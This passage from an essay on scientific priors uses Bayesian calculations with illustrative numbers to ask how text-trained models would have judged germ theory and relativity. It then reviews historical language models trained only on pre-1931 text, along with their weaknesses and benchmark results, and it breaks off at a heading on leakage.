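The fall in deaths is much weaker evidence for Semmelweis's explanation than for handwashing, because it also fits other explanations. Washing with chlorine would have removed decaying matter, but it would also have killed living organisms. It might even have removed a source of bad air, since Semmelweis himself judged by smell whether hands were clean. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) adds an extreme possibility, that traces of chlorine cured the women. Scholl concludes that Semmelweis's results securely support handwashing but leave the role of matter from corpses undecided.

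The table shows the difference using invented priors. The third column gives the chance that washing would greatly reduce deaths if the theory were true. The last column gives each theory's probability once everyone accepts that washing did greatly reduce deaths.

| Cause of the fever | Prior | Chance that washing works | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying matter on hands | 1% | 90% | 6% |
| Some other contagion | 10% | 70% | 44% |
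| Bad air in the wards | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Anything else | 49% | 0% | 0% |

The prior for the treatment is a weighted sum over the theories:

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.16

The claim that washing works therefore starts only 2.4 bits behind, although the decaying-matter theory that led Semmelweis to it starts 6.6 bits behind. The 16 bits from the clinic make it almost certain that washing works, but they raise the decaying-matter theory by only about 2.6 bits. A trial with a million women would raise it no more than that, because it would only confirm that washing works, which the remaining theories already explain.

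A text-trained prior can be badly wrong about a theory and still give good advice if other theories it considers recommend the same action. If only the unpopular theory had predicted that washing would help, the treatment would have started with the same low probability as the theory. A wrong theory can also mislead the next decision. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis in the first clinic, thought the disease traveled mainly through the air, and in 1864 the clinic installed an expensive ventilation system under his leadership.

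Other evidence could distinguish between some of the theories. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) translates an 1849 report by Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited the clinic. Before Semmelweis's time, the authorities had made the two clinics exchange wards, and the deaths moved with the first clinic. This is strong evidence against the theory that bad air in a particular building caused the deaths. But if it made that theory eight times less probable relative to the others, the probability of the decaying-matter theory would rise only from 6% to 10%, and most of the probability lost by the bad-air theory would go to other kinds of contagion.

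In October 1847 a woman with an infected cancer of the uterus occupied the bed where the doctors began their rounds. Eleven of the 12 women they examined after her caught childbed fever. Corpses could not have been the only source, so Semmelweis widened his theory to include decaying matter from living patients and required washing between examinations. He then tried to test the theory by putting pus and other fluids into the wombs of nine rabbits, and most of them developed similar damage. But he used large amounts and, as far as Scholl could find, no controls. Semmelweis's critic Friedrich Scanzoni thought it trivial that such crude treatment made rabbits ill. The rabbits would have become ill whether or not the harmful part of the fluid was alive.

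### Whether the critics had reasons

In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, Tulodziecki (2013) rejects the usual story that Semmelweis proved his case and stubborn doctors ignored him. Philosophers have long found the rejection of his views puzzling because they considered him an excellent reasoner. Tulodziecki argues that he was not one, which removes the puzzle. Part of the argument, as Kadar and Croft quote it, is that he had "already, unsuccessfully, insisted twice before" that he had found the only cause of the disease.

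If Semmelweis had blamed corpses alone, that would have been a legitimate reason for doubt. Kadar and Croft reply that he never published such a theory, and that his first public lecture, in May 1850, already included other sources. That defends Semmelweis, but it doesn't fully explain why his readers thought otherwise. Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, points out that two colleagues, Ferdinand Hebra and Joseph Skoda, announced the discovery for him and gave the impression that he was mainly concerned with corpses. Braun was still attributing the corpse-only view to him in 1855, and a model trained on what was in print would have done the same.

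Kadar and Croft think the main objection was instead that the fall in deaths might have been a natural fluctuation. An 1850 editorial in a Paris medical journal accepted the fall but not Semmelweis's explanation: "Who is not familiar with the capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics". His superior, Johann Klein, objected on the same grounds.

The objection was reasonable at first. Hebra's announcement of December 1847 compared six months of washing with April and May, two very bad months, and left out the three good months before them. By the method that gives 18 bits for the full record, six good months after a bad one give only about six bits, and a reader who suspected Hebra of choosing the comparison to impress would have given them less weight. By early 1849 the objection was weak. The longest run of months below 5% before washing was four, and there had now been 21. Critics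 who kept repeating the objection were slow to update, whatever their priors had been.

In *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) suggest that doctors might have accepted Semmelweis's results if his supporters had presented washing as a "black box" procedure, without any theory. They also stress that accepting the explanation meant admitting that doctors had killed thousands of their patients. Carter's evidence partly supports them, because nearly everyone who responded to Semmelweis's 1860 book agreed that decaying matter could cause childbed fever and that washing helped to prevent those cases. But they denied that every case had this one cause. Braun had listed 30 causes in 1855, including emotional disturbance, mistakes in diet and chilling.

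Semmelweis's critics were correct that childbed fever, as the term was then used, did not have a single cause. Physicians defined it by its symptoms and by the damage found after death, which several different disorders can produce. Carter argues that Semmelweis's claim could only become true if physicians redefined the disease by its cause, as they later did with tuberculosis. A model asked in 1855 whether all childbed fever has a single cause should therefore have answered no, but its low rating of the claim would not have helped anyone assess the idea behind it.

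Semmelweis's book misprints the births for February 1847 as 912 instead of 312. Lynøe and colleagues found that this error lowers the apparent mortality for the first five months of the year from 7.8% to 5.6%, which makes the later fall look smaller. Editors later cut many of his tables as repetitive, including ten from a widely used English translation. A model trained on the shortened editions would have been given his conclusions with much of the evidence missing.

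### One word for several theories

A model asked in 1850 whether diseases are contagious would have drawn on authors who meant different things by "contagion". For Henle, it was a microscopic parasite. In October 1845 a reviewer wrote in *Experiments in Inoculation, and Pathological Researches and Natural History* that research on "the parasitic origin of certain diseases" was now among the established contributions to pathology. But the book under review was about tapeworms and hydatids, the fluid-filled cysts that some worms form in the body. Its author, Klencke, reported finding them in the brain, the heart and the blood. The reviewer's confidence was justified for some diseases, but it gave little reason to believe that anything similar caused cholera.

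Henle's own theory also mixed correct and incorrect claims. He thought that parasites might travel along the skin to reach oxygen and that they were highly unlikely to spread through the blood. As with Wegener's estimate of Greenland's speed, the exact theory deserved a much lower probability than the general claim that living organisms cause contagion. A model that didn't separate the two could have counted each refuted detail as evidence against the general claim.

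The debate over childbed fever was even more confusing because it involved two separate questions: what caused the disease and how it spread. Braun, one of Semmelweis's chief opponents, took up Henle's parasites and proposed that the air carried their germs into the women's wounds. Semmelweis rejected Braun's whole account, including the germs. Semmelweis was therefore closer to the truth about the route, and Braun about the cause. A model that learned which ideas appear together would have associated germs with ventilation, and handwashing with decaying matter. It would have assigned a low probability to the correct combination, germs on hands, because hardly anyone defended it.

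From 1863, Braun's assistant, Carl Mayrhofer, described moving microorganisms in discharges from more than a hundred women with childbed fever. At first he agreed with Braun that the air carried them, but by 1865 he had concluded that the examining finger usually did. He also grew the organisms in a sugar solution, filtered them out and injected them into rabbits, which died. His work was at first well received in Vienna and then largely neglected.

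A researcher could reduce this confusion by asking a model for predictions instead of its opinion of "contagion". For example, the researcher could ask whether the air of a ward should be dangerous if nobody touches the patients, or whether infected fluid becomes harmless when heavily diluted. The theories imply different answers even where their authors use the same word.

### From Snow to Koch

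The London physician John Snow had evidence much like Semmelweis's. In 1854 he compared households supplied by two water companies and found far more cholera deaths where the water came from a sewage-polluted part of the Thames. This was strong evidence for changing the water supply, but it did not identify what in the water caused the disease. The link was also hard to see in everyday experience. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* notes that dirty water, foul air, poverty and malnutrition usually occurred together, so most outbreaks also fit the miasma theory.

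Louis Pasteur began his work on fermentation in 1857 and later showed that specific organisms cause diseases in silkworms. In the late 1860s the surgeon Joseph Lister, citing Pasteur, began using antiseptics against wound infection. Here too, a treatment gained support from people who disagreed about why it worked. Lynøe and colleagues think surgeons accepted Lister's method fairly quickly because his spray treated the air above the wound, which fit the miasma theory and did not imply that surgeons' hands spread infection.

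Moving from treatment to theory required experiments for which the rival theories predicted different results. In 1863 Casimir Davaine showed that a certain bacterium always accompanied anthrax, a disease of livestock. But the bacterium might have been a product of the disease, so this was only modest evidence about the cause. In 1876 Robert Koch grew the bacteria outside the body and showed that they could still produce anthrax.

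Growing the organisms repeatedly in fresh fluid made the evidence much stronger. If a researcher moves one part in a hundred of an infected fluid into a clean one, lets it stand, and does this eight times in succession, only one part in ten million billion of the original fluid is left. By then a poison or decaying matter should be harmless, while an organism that multiplies should be as dangerous as before. If a rival theory gave continued infection a 1% chance, a single success would be more than six bits of evidence against it. Semmelweis's 21 months could not provide evidence of this kind. The same reasoning also meets an objection from Professor Levy, a critic in Copenhagen, that the matter under a doctor's fingernails was too little to kill anyone. This was a fair objection to decaying matter as the cause, but it doesn't apply to an organism, because a tiny amount can grow into a lethal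 one.

Koch applied such methods to wound infections in 1878 and tuberculosis in 1882, and had identified the cholera bacterium by 1884. *The making of a controversy* reports that the idea that bacteria cause disease first met with skepticism, and that researchers responded by developing rules of proof.

The German hygienist Max von Pettenkofer accepted that bacteria played a role in disease but rejected Koch's account of how they spread. He held that germs leave a patient in a harmless state and must ripen outside the body before they can cause the disease again. *The German Society of Naturalists and Physicians*, a nineteenth-century account, calls this a step forward but too absolute. Like Brahe's system, Pettenkofer's theory accommodated much of the evidence for its rival. It explained why cholera could depend on local conditions and why patients did not always infect those who nursed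 them. Finding the bacterium in patients was nearly as probable on his view as on Koch's, so it hardly helped to decide between them. But the two views led to different measures, since Pettenkofer's made it more urgent to clean up the ground than to keep patients' waste out of the drinking water.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

The discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers is often told as a modern version of the Semmelweis story. Doctors used to blame ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s the Australian researchers Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of most of the ulcer patients they examined. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

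Many specialists doubted Marshall and Warren, but the dates do not suggest that medicine shut them out. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published their findings in 1983 and 1984. Over the next ten years, researchers found in trials that ulcers returned much less often once antibiotics had removed the infection. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The trials were better evidence than the original biopsies because many people carry the bacterium without ever having an ulcer. Until the trial results came in, a doctor could reasonably suspect that the bacterium just grew well in stomachs that were already damaged.

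## Relativity, 1887 to 1919

Physicists had published most of the equations of special relativity before Einstein's paper on it appeared in September 1905. A model trained on everything printed up to that summer would have had them, along with a clear statement of the relativity principle. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, had much less precedent in print.

### What was in print by 1905

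The equations came out of a long series of failures to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. *From Drag to Invariance* (Weinstein, 2025) traces them to 1810, when François Arago looked at starlight through a prism. He expected the Earth's motion to change the bending of the light by about six arcseconds over the year, and saw no change.

Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 is the best-known test for motion through the ether. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms and back, and recombined them. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v and light at speed c, the round trip along the direction of motion should take longer than the perpendicular one by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The Earth's orbital speed is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the difference is five parts in a billion. Their instrument could have shown this as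 a shift of several tenths of a band in a pattern of light and dark bands, but the shifts they saw were far smaller. In 1903 Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble hung a charged capacitor from a fine wire to see whether motion through the ether would turn it, and it did not.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and explained why nobody could detect it. In the early 1890s he and George FitzGerald suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to cancel the delay in Michelson and Morley's experiment. In 1895 Lorentz added "local time", a time variable that depends on position. By 1904 he had the equations that physicists still use to convert one observer's measurements into another's, apart from a scale factor that the French mathematician Henri Poincaré soon showed to be one:

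x′ = γ(x − vt)  and  t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Poincaré supplied much of the interpretation. In 1898 he pointed out that deciding whether distant events are simultaneous requires a rule, such as synchronizing clocks with light signals. In 1900 he showed that moving observers who synchronized their clocks this way would get Lorentz's local time. The table draws on Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*.

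| Part of special relativity | Publication before Einstein's paper |
|---|---|
| Moving objects contract | FitzGerald and Lorentz, early 1890s |
| Light signals synchronize clocks | Poincaré, 1898 and 1900 |
| Moving clocks run slow | Lorentz, 1904, for electromagnetic clocks |
| The laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion | Poincaré, 1904 |
| The conversion equations | Lorentz, 1904; Poincaré, 1905 |
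| The rule for adding velocities | None (Poincaré's version appeared in 1906) |
| All of this follows from two postulates, without an ether | None |
| No observer's time is the true one | None |

These works were easy to find. Poincaré's 1904 lecture on the relativity principle appeared in English in January 1905, and mathematicians in Göttingen discussed it the same month. A German review journal summarized Lorentz's equations in February. Historians still argue about which of these Einstein had read, but a model could have learned from all of them. A model with a cutoff only a few years earlier, such as GPT-1900, would have missed both Lorentz's final equations and Poincaré's lecture.

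The missing step was to treat local time as simply time. Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, model Einstein's path to this idea as a search for a computer program, in which the main move is to swap an assumption with a conclusion. Their work supports the view that such a step can follow explicit rules. But they took the search rules from reconstructions of Einstein's own reasoning, so their work is weak evidence that a system would have found the step in 1905.

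Some leading physicists thought that little of importance was left to find. At the opening of a Chicago laboratory in 1894, Michelson said that most of the "grand underlying principles" seemed firmly established. He quoted an unnamed "eminent physicist" as saying that future truths would be found "in the sixth place of decimals". Writers often identify this physicist as Lord Kelvin. Michelson repeated the phrase in a 1903 book and called the chance that new discoveries would replace the fundamental laws "exceedingly remote".

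A model might have learned from such remarks to give every revolutionary theory a low prior, although Michelson was arguing for more precise measurement, which he expected to reveal small exceptions that would lead to further laws. His advice about where to look was good, because the effect he and Morley failed to find would have been in the ninth decimal place.

### Two theories with the same predictions

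Einstein derived Lorentz's equations from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and light has the same speed for all of them. In Lorentz's theory, only an observer at rest in the ether measures true lengths and times, because motion distorts everyone else's rulers and clocks. In Einstein's theory, no observer has this special status. Experimenters can't detect this difference with rulers and clocks, because both theories use the same equations to predict the readings. For these experiments the Bayes factor between the theories is one, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

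A text-trained model's penalty on Einstein would have depended heavily on what it was asked. Physicists in 1906 generally wrote of a single "Lorentz-Einstein" theory, so a model trained on their papers might have rated Einstein's equations as highly as Lorentz's. But if it had been asked whether the ether exists, the answer would probably have been yes. Poincaré had conceded in 1904 that "perhaps the ether will be rejected as useless", but he preferred to keep it for the time being.

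A model with a prior learned from text could have favored Lorentz's theory over Einstein's without predicting the behavior of light and electrons any less accurately. In principle, new kinds of force could distinguish the theories. Lorentz assumed that other forces, such as elasticity, change with motion just as electromagnetic ones do. Einstein's postulates imply that every force does, including those not yet discovered. If a follower of Lorentz gave each new force an even chance of following this rule, each one that did would provide one bit of evidence for Einstein. Physicists later found two more forces, both in atomic nuclei, and both follow the rule, which adds only two bits. The evidence would be weaker for a follower of Lorentz who had come to expect the pattern.

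A prior based on description length might favor Einstein's theory, since its two postulates take less space to state than an ether and a set of distortions that hide it. But if the description only has to produce the predictions, the same short program works for both theories, so neither has an advantage.

### Kaufmann's electrons

Other experiments could count against both theories at once. From 1901 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann measured how the mass of electrons from radium increases with their speed. He used electric and magnetic fields to deflect the electrons in perpendicular directions, so they traced a curve on a photographic plate. Each point on the curve corresponded to a speed and a mass.

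Weinstein (2012), in *Variation of Mass with Velocity*, sets out the competing formulas. Max Abraham assumed that the electron is a rigid sphere. Alfred Bucherer assumed that it flattens as it moves but keeps its volume, and Lorentz that it contracts only along its direction of motion. Einstein reached Lorentz's formula without assuming anything about the electron's shape. The formulas give these values for an electron's resistance to a sideways push, as a multiple of its mass at rest:

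| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Abraham | Bucherer | Lorentz and Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.29 |

In 1905 Kaufmann concluded that his measurements contradicted the theories of Lorentz and Einstein. If so, he wrote, the attempt to base all of physics on the relativity principle had failed. Max Planck reanalyzed the data and found no serious mistake. At a meeting in Stuttgart in September 1906, he argued that the measurements did not quite fit Abraham's theory either, and that its smaller deviation was no reason to prefer it. Kaufmann replied that the deviations from Lorentz's theory were too large to be errors of observation. Planck knew he was in a minority, and in 1907 he described the supporters of the relativity principle as "such a modest group".

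Einstein answered in a review article that December. He admitted that Abraham's and Bucherer's curves were significantly closer to the data than his own. But he gave their theories a rather small probability, because no broader theory supported their assumptions about the electron's shape. He said that only more varied observations could show whether the deviations came from an unknown source of error.

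Einstein was relying on a prior, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how this could be reasonable. Suppose he considered his own theory five bits more probable than Abraham's, and thought there was a 10% chance that a hidden fault would have produced Kaufmann's curve even if relativity was right. The measurements could then favor Abraham by a factor of at most about ten, or 3.3 bits, which leaves Einstein's theory at least 1.7 bits ahead. A physicist who agreed about the risk of a fault but started with the two theories equally likely could have updated just as correctly and ended up favoring Abraham by ten to one.

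Bucherer repeated the measurements in 1908 with a more precise method, and his results supported Lorentz and Einstein against his own theory. He wrote to Einstein that he was surprised, because he had still trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he started. He may have been less committed to the old view than this suggests, since Weinstein reports that he had been almost ready to give up his own theory at the Stuttgart meeting. The physicist Adolf Bestelmeyer disputed Bucherer's results, but two further experiments agreed with them in 1914 and 1915. In 1938 and 1954, other physicists argued that none of these early measurements were accurate enough to decide between the theories.

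Kaufmann's results would have been hard for Scientist AI to sort into facts and claims. The marks on his plates were facts, but the electron masses he derived from them depended on his assumptions about the fields and on a long calculation. A system that treated the masses as direct measurements would have ruled out special relativity from 1905 on.

### Mercury's orbit

The first evidence for general relativity, an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, had been in the literature for more than half a century and would have been in the training data of a system with Hassabis's 1911 cutoff. As seen from the Earth, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves forward by 5,599 arcseconds per century. The slow shift in the direction of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets for 531, which leaves 43 that Newton's theory did not explain.

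To explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, astronomers had suggested the planet Vulcan, rings of matter around the Sun, and a slightly flattened Sun. Simon Newcomb proposed that the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law might differ slightly from two. Each of these explanations had a quantity that could be adjusted to fit the observations, such as Vulcan's mass. General relativity had no such quantity, and it predicted an advance of 42.9 arcseconds per century.

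Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, calculate how much the evidence from Mercury's orbit should have mattered to a Bayesian in the early 1920s. For the observed shift, they use 41.6 arcseconds per century, with a standard deviation of 2.0, from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who was arguing against relativity. They compare relativity with a "fudged" version of Newton's theory that has one adjustable quantity. Before seeing the data, supporters of the fudged theory should have considered a shift of zero most likely, since Newton's theory worked so well elsewhere. A shift of more than about 100 arcseconds would have noticeably affected Venus, the Earth and Mars. Jefferys and Berger therefore spread the fudged theory's predictions over a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 50.

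The height of each theory's curve at 41.6 measures how strongly it predicted that value:

Bayes factor = 0.16 / 0.0056 ≈ 28.6

This is about 4.8 bits in favor of Einstein. Both theories are compatible with the observation, but the fudged theory had to spread its probability over many values that did not occur. The choice of 50 makes little difference. The Bayes factor is at least 27.76 for a bell curve of any width, and at least 15, or 3.9 bits, for any symmetric distribution that decreases with distance from zero.

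The bell curve's symmetry matters more, because an extra planet or a ring inside Mercury's orbit would normally move the orbit's closest point to the Sun forward, not backward. Removing the negative half of the curve doubles its height at 41.6 and reduces the evidence for Einstein's theory by one bit. But nobody could confirm a sighting of Vulcan, the proposed planet, and Harold Jeffreys argued in 1921 that there was too little matter near the Sun for the rings to work.

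The table shows what the 28.6 does to different starting points.

| General relativity's starting position | Its probability after Mercury |
|---|---|
| Even | 97% |
| 3.2 bits behind (a prior of 10%) | 76% |
| 5 bits behind | 47% |
| 10 bits behind | 3% |
| 20 bits behind | 0.003% |

*Ockham's Razor* (2012), a blog post that reworks the calculation, cites the second row as a sign that the choice of prior often matters little. That is true when priors disagree mildly, but the evidence from Mercury could not have overcome a ten-bit penalty. The strength of that evidence was limited mainly by the precision of the measurement. With an error of 0.1 arcseconds instead of 2.0, an exact match would have provided about 9.5 bits.

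Einstein also knew the observed shift in Mercury's orbit while he was developing the theory. In 1913 he and Michele Besso had calculated the shift from an earlier version and gotten 18 arcseconds. Einstein did not adjust the final version to fit the observation, but it was one of several he might have settled on. If four versions were equally plausible, each deserved a quarter of the prior for the general idea, so the prior for the version that worked would have been two bits lower.

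### The eclipse of 1919

Light provided a different kind of test because both theories made definite predictions. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory predicted half that, about 0.87 arcseconds, if light consists of particles that fall under gravity.

British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 29, 1919, from Sobral in Brazil and from Príncipe, an island off West Africa. The best plates, from a small telescope at Sobral, gave a deflection of starlight of 1.98 arcseconds, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The Príncipe plates gave 1.61, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. If the errors were normally distributed, the Sobral result favored Einstein's prediction over Newton's by about 27 bits, and the Príncipe result favored it by about 2 bits.

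The figure of 27 bits is far too high because it ignores possible faults in the equipment. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to Newton's value. The astronomers gave this result little weight because the telescope's images were out of focus, probably from the Sun's heat. They seem to have been right, since a remeasurement of those plates in 1979 gave about 1.55. But the original result also showed that an eclipse telescope could be wrong by almost the whole difference between the two theories' predictions. If a fault had a 1% chance of producing the other results under Newton's theory, the eclipse provided at most about 6.6 bits.

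Mercury and the eclipse together would then have provided about 11 bits of evidence. A system that started with general relativity ten bits behind would have given it a probability of about 74% at the end of 1919, and one that started with it 20 bits behind would still have given it 0.3%. Newspapers reported the eclipse as a triumph for Einstein, but some scientists were not convinced, and the Nobel committee awarded him the 1921 prize for his work on the photoelectric effect instead. Much stronger evidence came from the late 1960s onward, when astronomers measured the bending of radio waves with instruments that lacked the weaknesses of an eclipse telescope.

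### A prior built from rules

General relativity's prior could also come from its fit with well-tested principles. Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, propose a method for calculating such a prior without counting texts. They list the rules that an established theory has confirmed by repeated tests, such as the conservation of energy, and call this list the theory's grammar. A new theory pays a cost for each rule it breaks without an independent reason:

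prior ∝ e^(−α × number of unmotivated violations)

With α set to one, each violation multiplies the prior by 0.37, a penalty of 1.4 bits. This choice is based on an estimate that the rule-breaking theory won 20 to 40% of past disputes, which would put α between about 0.4 and 1.4. The method also allows heavier weights for better-tested rules, but the historical examples count every rule equally.

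They apply it to four episodes. Converted to bits, the results are:

| Episode | Rules on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity or Newton | Those of 1900 | 5.8 bits against relativity |
| General relativity or Newton | Those of 1915, including special relativity | 2.9 bits for relativity |
| Special relativity or Lorentz | No observer has a special status | 1.4 bits for Einstein |
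| The neutrino or failure of energy conservation | Conservation laws | 4.3 bits for the neutrino |
| Parity violation | Parity holds for every force | 1.4 bits against violation |

General relativity breaks four rules that physicists accepted in 1900: time is absolute, measurements convert between moving observers by the Galilean transformation, space is flat, and gravity acts instantly. By 1915 physicists had accepted special relativity, which Newton's instantaneous gravity contradicts.

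In some radioactive decays, energy seemed to disappear. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the exact conservation of energy, while in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried the energy away. Experiments at the time could not show which explanation was right. Physicists did not detect the neutrino until 1956, so a prior based on conservation laws would have favored the right answer for 26 years before the detection.

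The method appears to fail on parity. Parity conservation means that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible. In the 1950s physicists were puzzled by two particles that seemed identical except that they decayed into states of opposite parity. Either they were two different particles, or they were one and parity was not always conserved. A list that included parity conservation would have favored two particles. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu's experiment on radioactive cobalt showed that the weak force, which causes such decays, violates parity. Jimenez and colleagues attribute the failure to the list. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang had pointed out in 1956 that nobody had tested parity conservation for the weak force, so the list should not have included it for that force.

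The method's penalties are small, which limits the damage when the list is wrong. Even with the rules of 1900, the evidence from Mercury would have cut general relativity's deficit from 5.8 bits to about one, giving it a probability of 34%, and the eclipse would have put it well ahead. The 5.8-bit penalty is probably too large, because it treats the four violations as independent, and a theory that gives up absolute time can hardly keep the old conversion rule or instant gravity.

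### Choosing the rules afterward

Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight could bias their historical tests. To limit this, they allow only rules that physicists had confirmed before each episode, but they still have to choose which of those rules to include. Their list for 1900 includes absolute time, which special relativity abolishes. Their list for comparing Einstein with Lorentz in 1905 omits it, so Einstein's theory breaks no rules. If absolute time were still on the list, each theory would break one rule, and Einstein's 1.4-bit advantage would disappear.

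The exemption for violations with an independent reason is just as flexible. Jimenez and colleagues say that the puzzle of the two particles was itself a reason to consider parity violation, which removes the penalty. By the same reasoning, the missing energy gave Bohr a reason to question energy conservation, so his proposal should be exempt too. Yet Jimenez and colleagues penalize Bohr, who was wrong, and exempt Lee and Yang, who were right. The difference may be principled, since physicists had tested energy conservation far more widely than parity. But someone applying the method in 1930 or 1956 would have had to judge this without knowing the outcome.

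Written opinion can also influence the list of rules. If someone in 1905 had asked a language model for the best-confirmed rules of physics, its answer would probably have included absolute time and might have included the ether. The advantage over a purely text-trained prior is that Einstein's theory would have been penalized only 1.4 bits for violating each mistaken rule, however many textbooks repeated it, so a ten-bit penalty would have required seven violations.

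As with Thagard and Nowak's simulation of the drift debate, a fairer test would need people who did not know the outcomes. Open questions avoid this problem, and Jimenez and colleagues apply their method to one. Recent maps of the galaxies hint that dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, has changed over time. The method puts a penalty of 1.4 bits on the version that best fits the maps, because in it the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density crosses −1, which the simplest theories do not allow. It does not penalize change itself. Hindsight could not have influenced this choice of rules, though a single result would be weak evidence for or against a preference of less than three to one.

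## Experiments with models trained only on old text

Another way to keep hindsight out of a test is to train a model only on text written before a chosen date. Several groups built such historical language models in 2025 and 2026. A researcher can measure the probabilities that one of these models assigns to statements about relativity, whereas Felin and Holweg had to imagine the output of their 1633 model.

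The direct results so far come only from physics and astronomy. In the most relevant experiment, a model trained on text from before 1900 assigned higher probability to classical statements about physics than to modern ones, and extra training on physics books increased the difference. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for continental drift or germ theory.

### Why a modern model can't play the part

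Asking a modern model to pretend that the year is 1914 would be much cheaper than training one only on old text, but Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove what a model has learned about later events. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether prompting alone could get a modern model to write period prose. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, asked it to continue them, and had a second model estimate when each continuation was written. Most of the estimates fell around the early twenty-first century, even when the prompt included 20 examples of period prose. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914,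 produced continuations whose estimated dates nearly matched those of genuine passages.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of period passages, corrected the style of the model's answers but not their content. When experts had to pick which of four answers to a question came from a real book of the time, they chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The questions covered subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus and doctors now attribute to a vitamin deficiency. Models that were only prompted added disclaimers to up to 20% of their answers, such as that something was "not yet known" in 1914. A model that can list what people did not yet know has learned which theories were later accepted, so its probabilities can't serve as a prior from 1914.

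### The models

The largest historical model with a published description is talkie-1930, trained on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). TypewriterLM was trained mostly on books in Harvard's libraries (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Göttlich and colleagues built the Ranke-4B family at the University of Zurich, and Michael Hla built GPT-1900 and a successor, *GPT-1905*. The newest is a Classical Chinese model presented in *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), released in October.

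| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 |
| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | About 40 billion tokens | 1905 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1 billion | 1.3 billion characters | 1840 |

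In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much larger model that summer, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still listed talkie among the largest historical models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

### Why they are weak

Models trained only on old text have little training data, and much of it contains errors. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software has to convert scanned images of every page into text. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription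 makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training data is meant to exclude.

Luo and colleagues tested several models on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible ending to an everyday description. Guessing would score 25%. TypewriterLM scored 36%, GPT-1900 32% and talkie 50%. Talkie's score was about the same as that of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Some of the gap between old-text and modern models comes from the test's wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

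Luo and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of history by describing events and asking for the year and some further detail. After training to follow instructions, TypewriterLM answered correctly for about 6% of the events before its cutoff, and talkie for about 35%. Without that training, they answered correctly for 1% and 3%, so a model can contain information that it rarely produces when asked.

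If a weak model fails to derive relativity, that is little evidence about whether the literature of 1905 contained enough to derive it. The weakness also affects how the model rates theories, because a model that doesn't understand a theory can still respond to its wording.

Some results are more encouraging. Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of programs in Python, a computer language from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. When shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. This is slight evidence that such a model can apply an idea in a new setting, though the examples supplied nearly everything it needed.

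### Leakage

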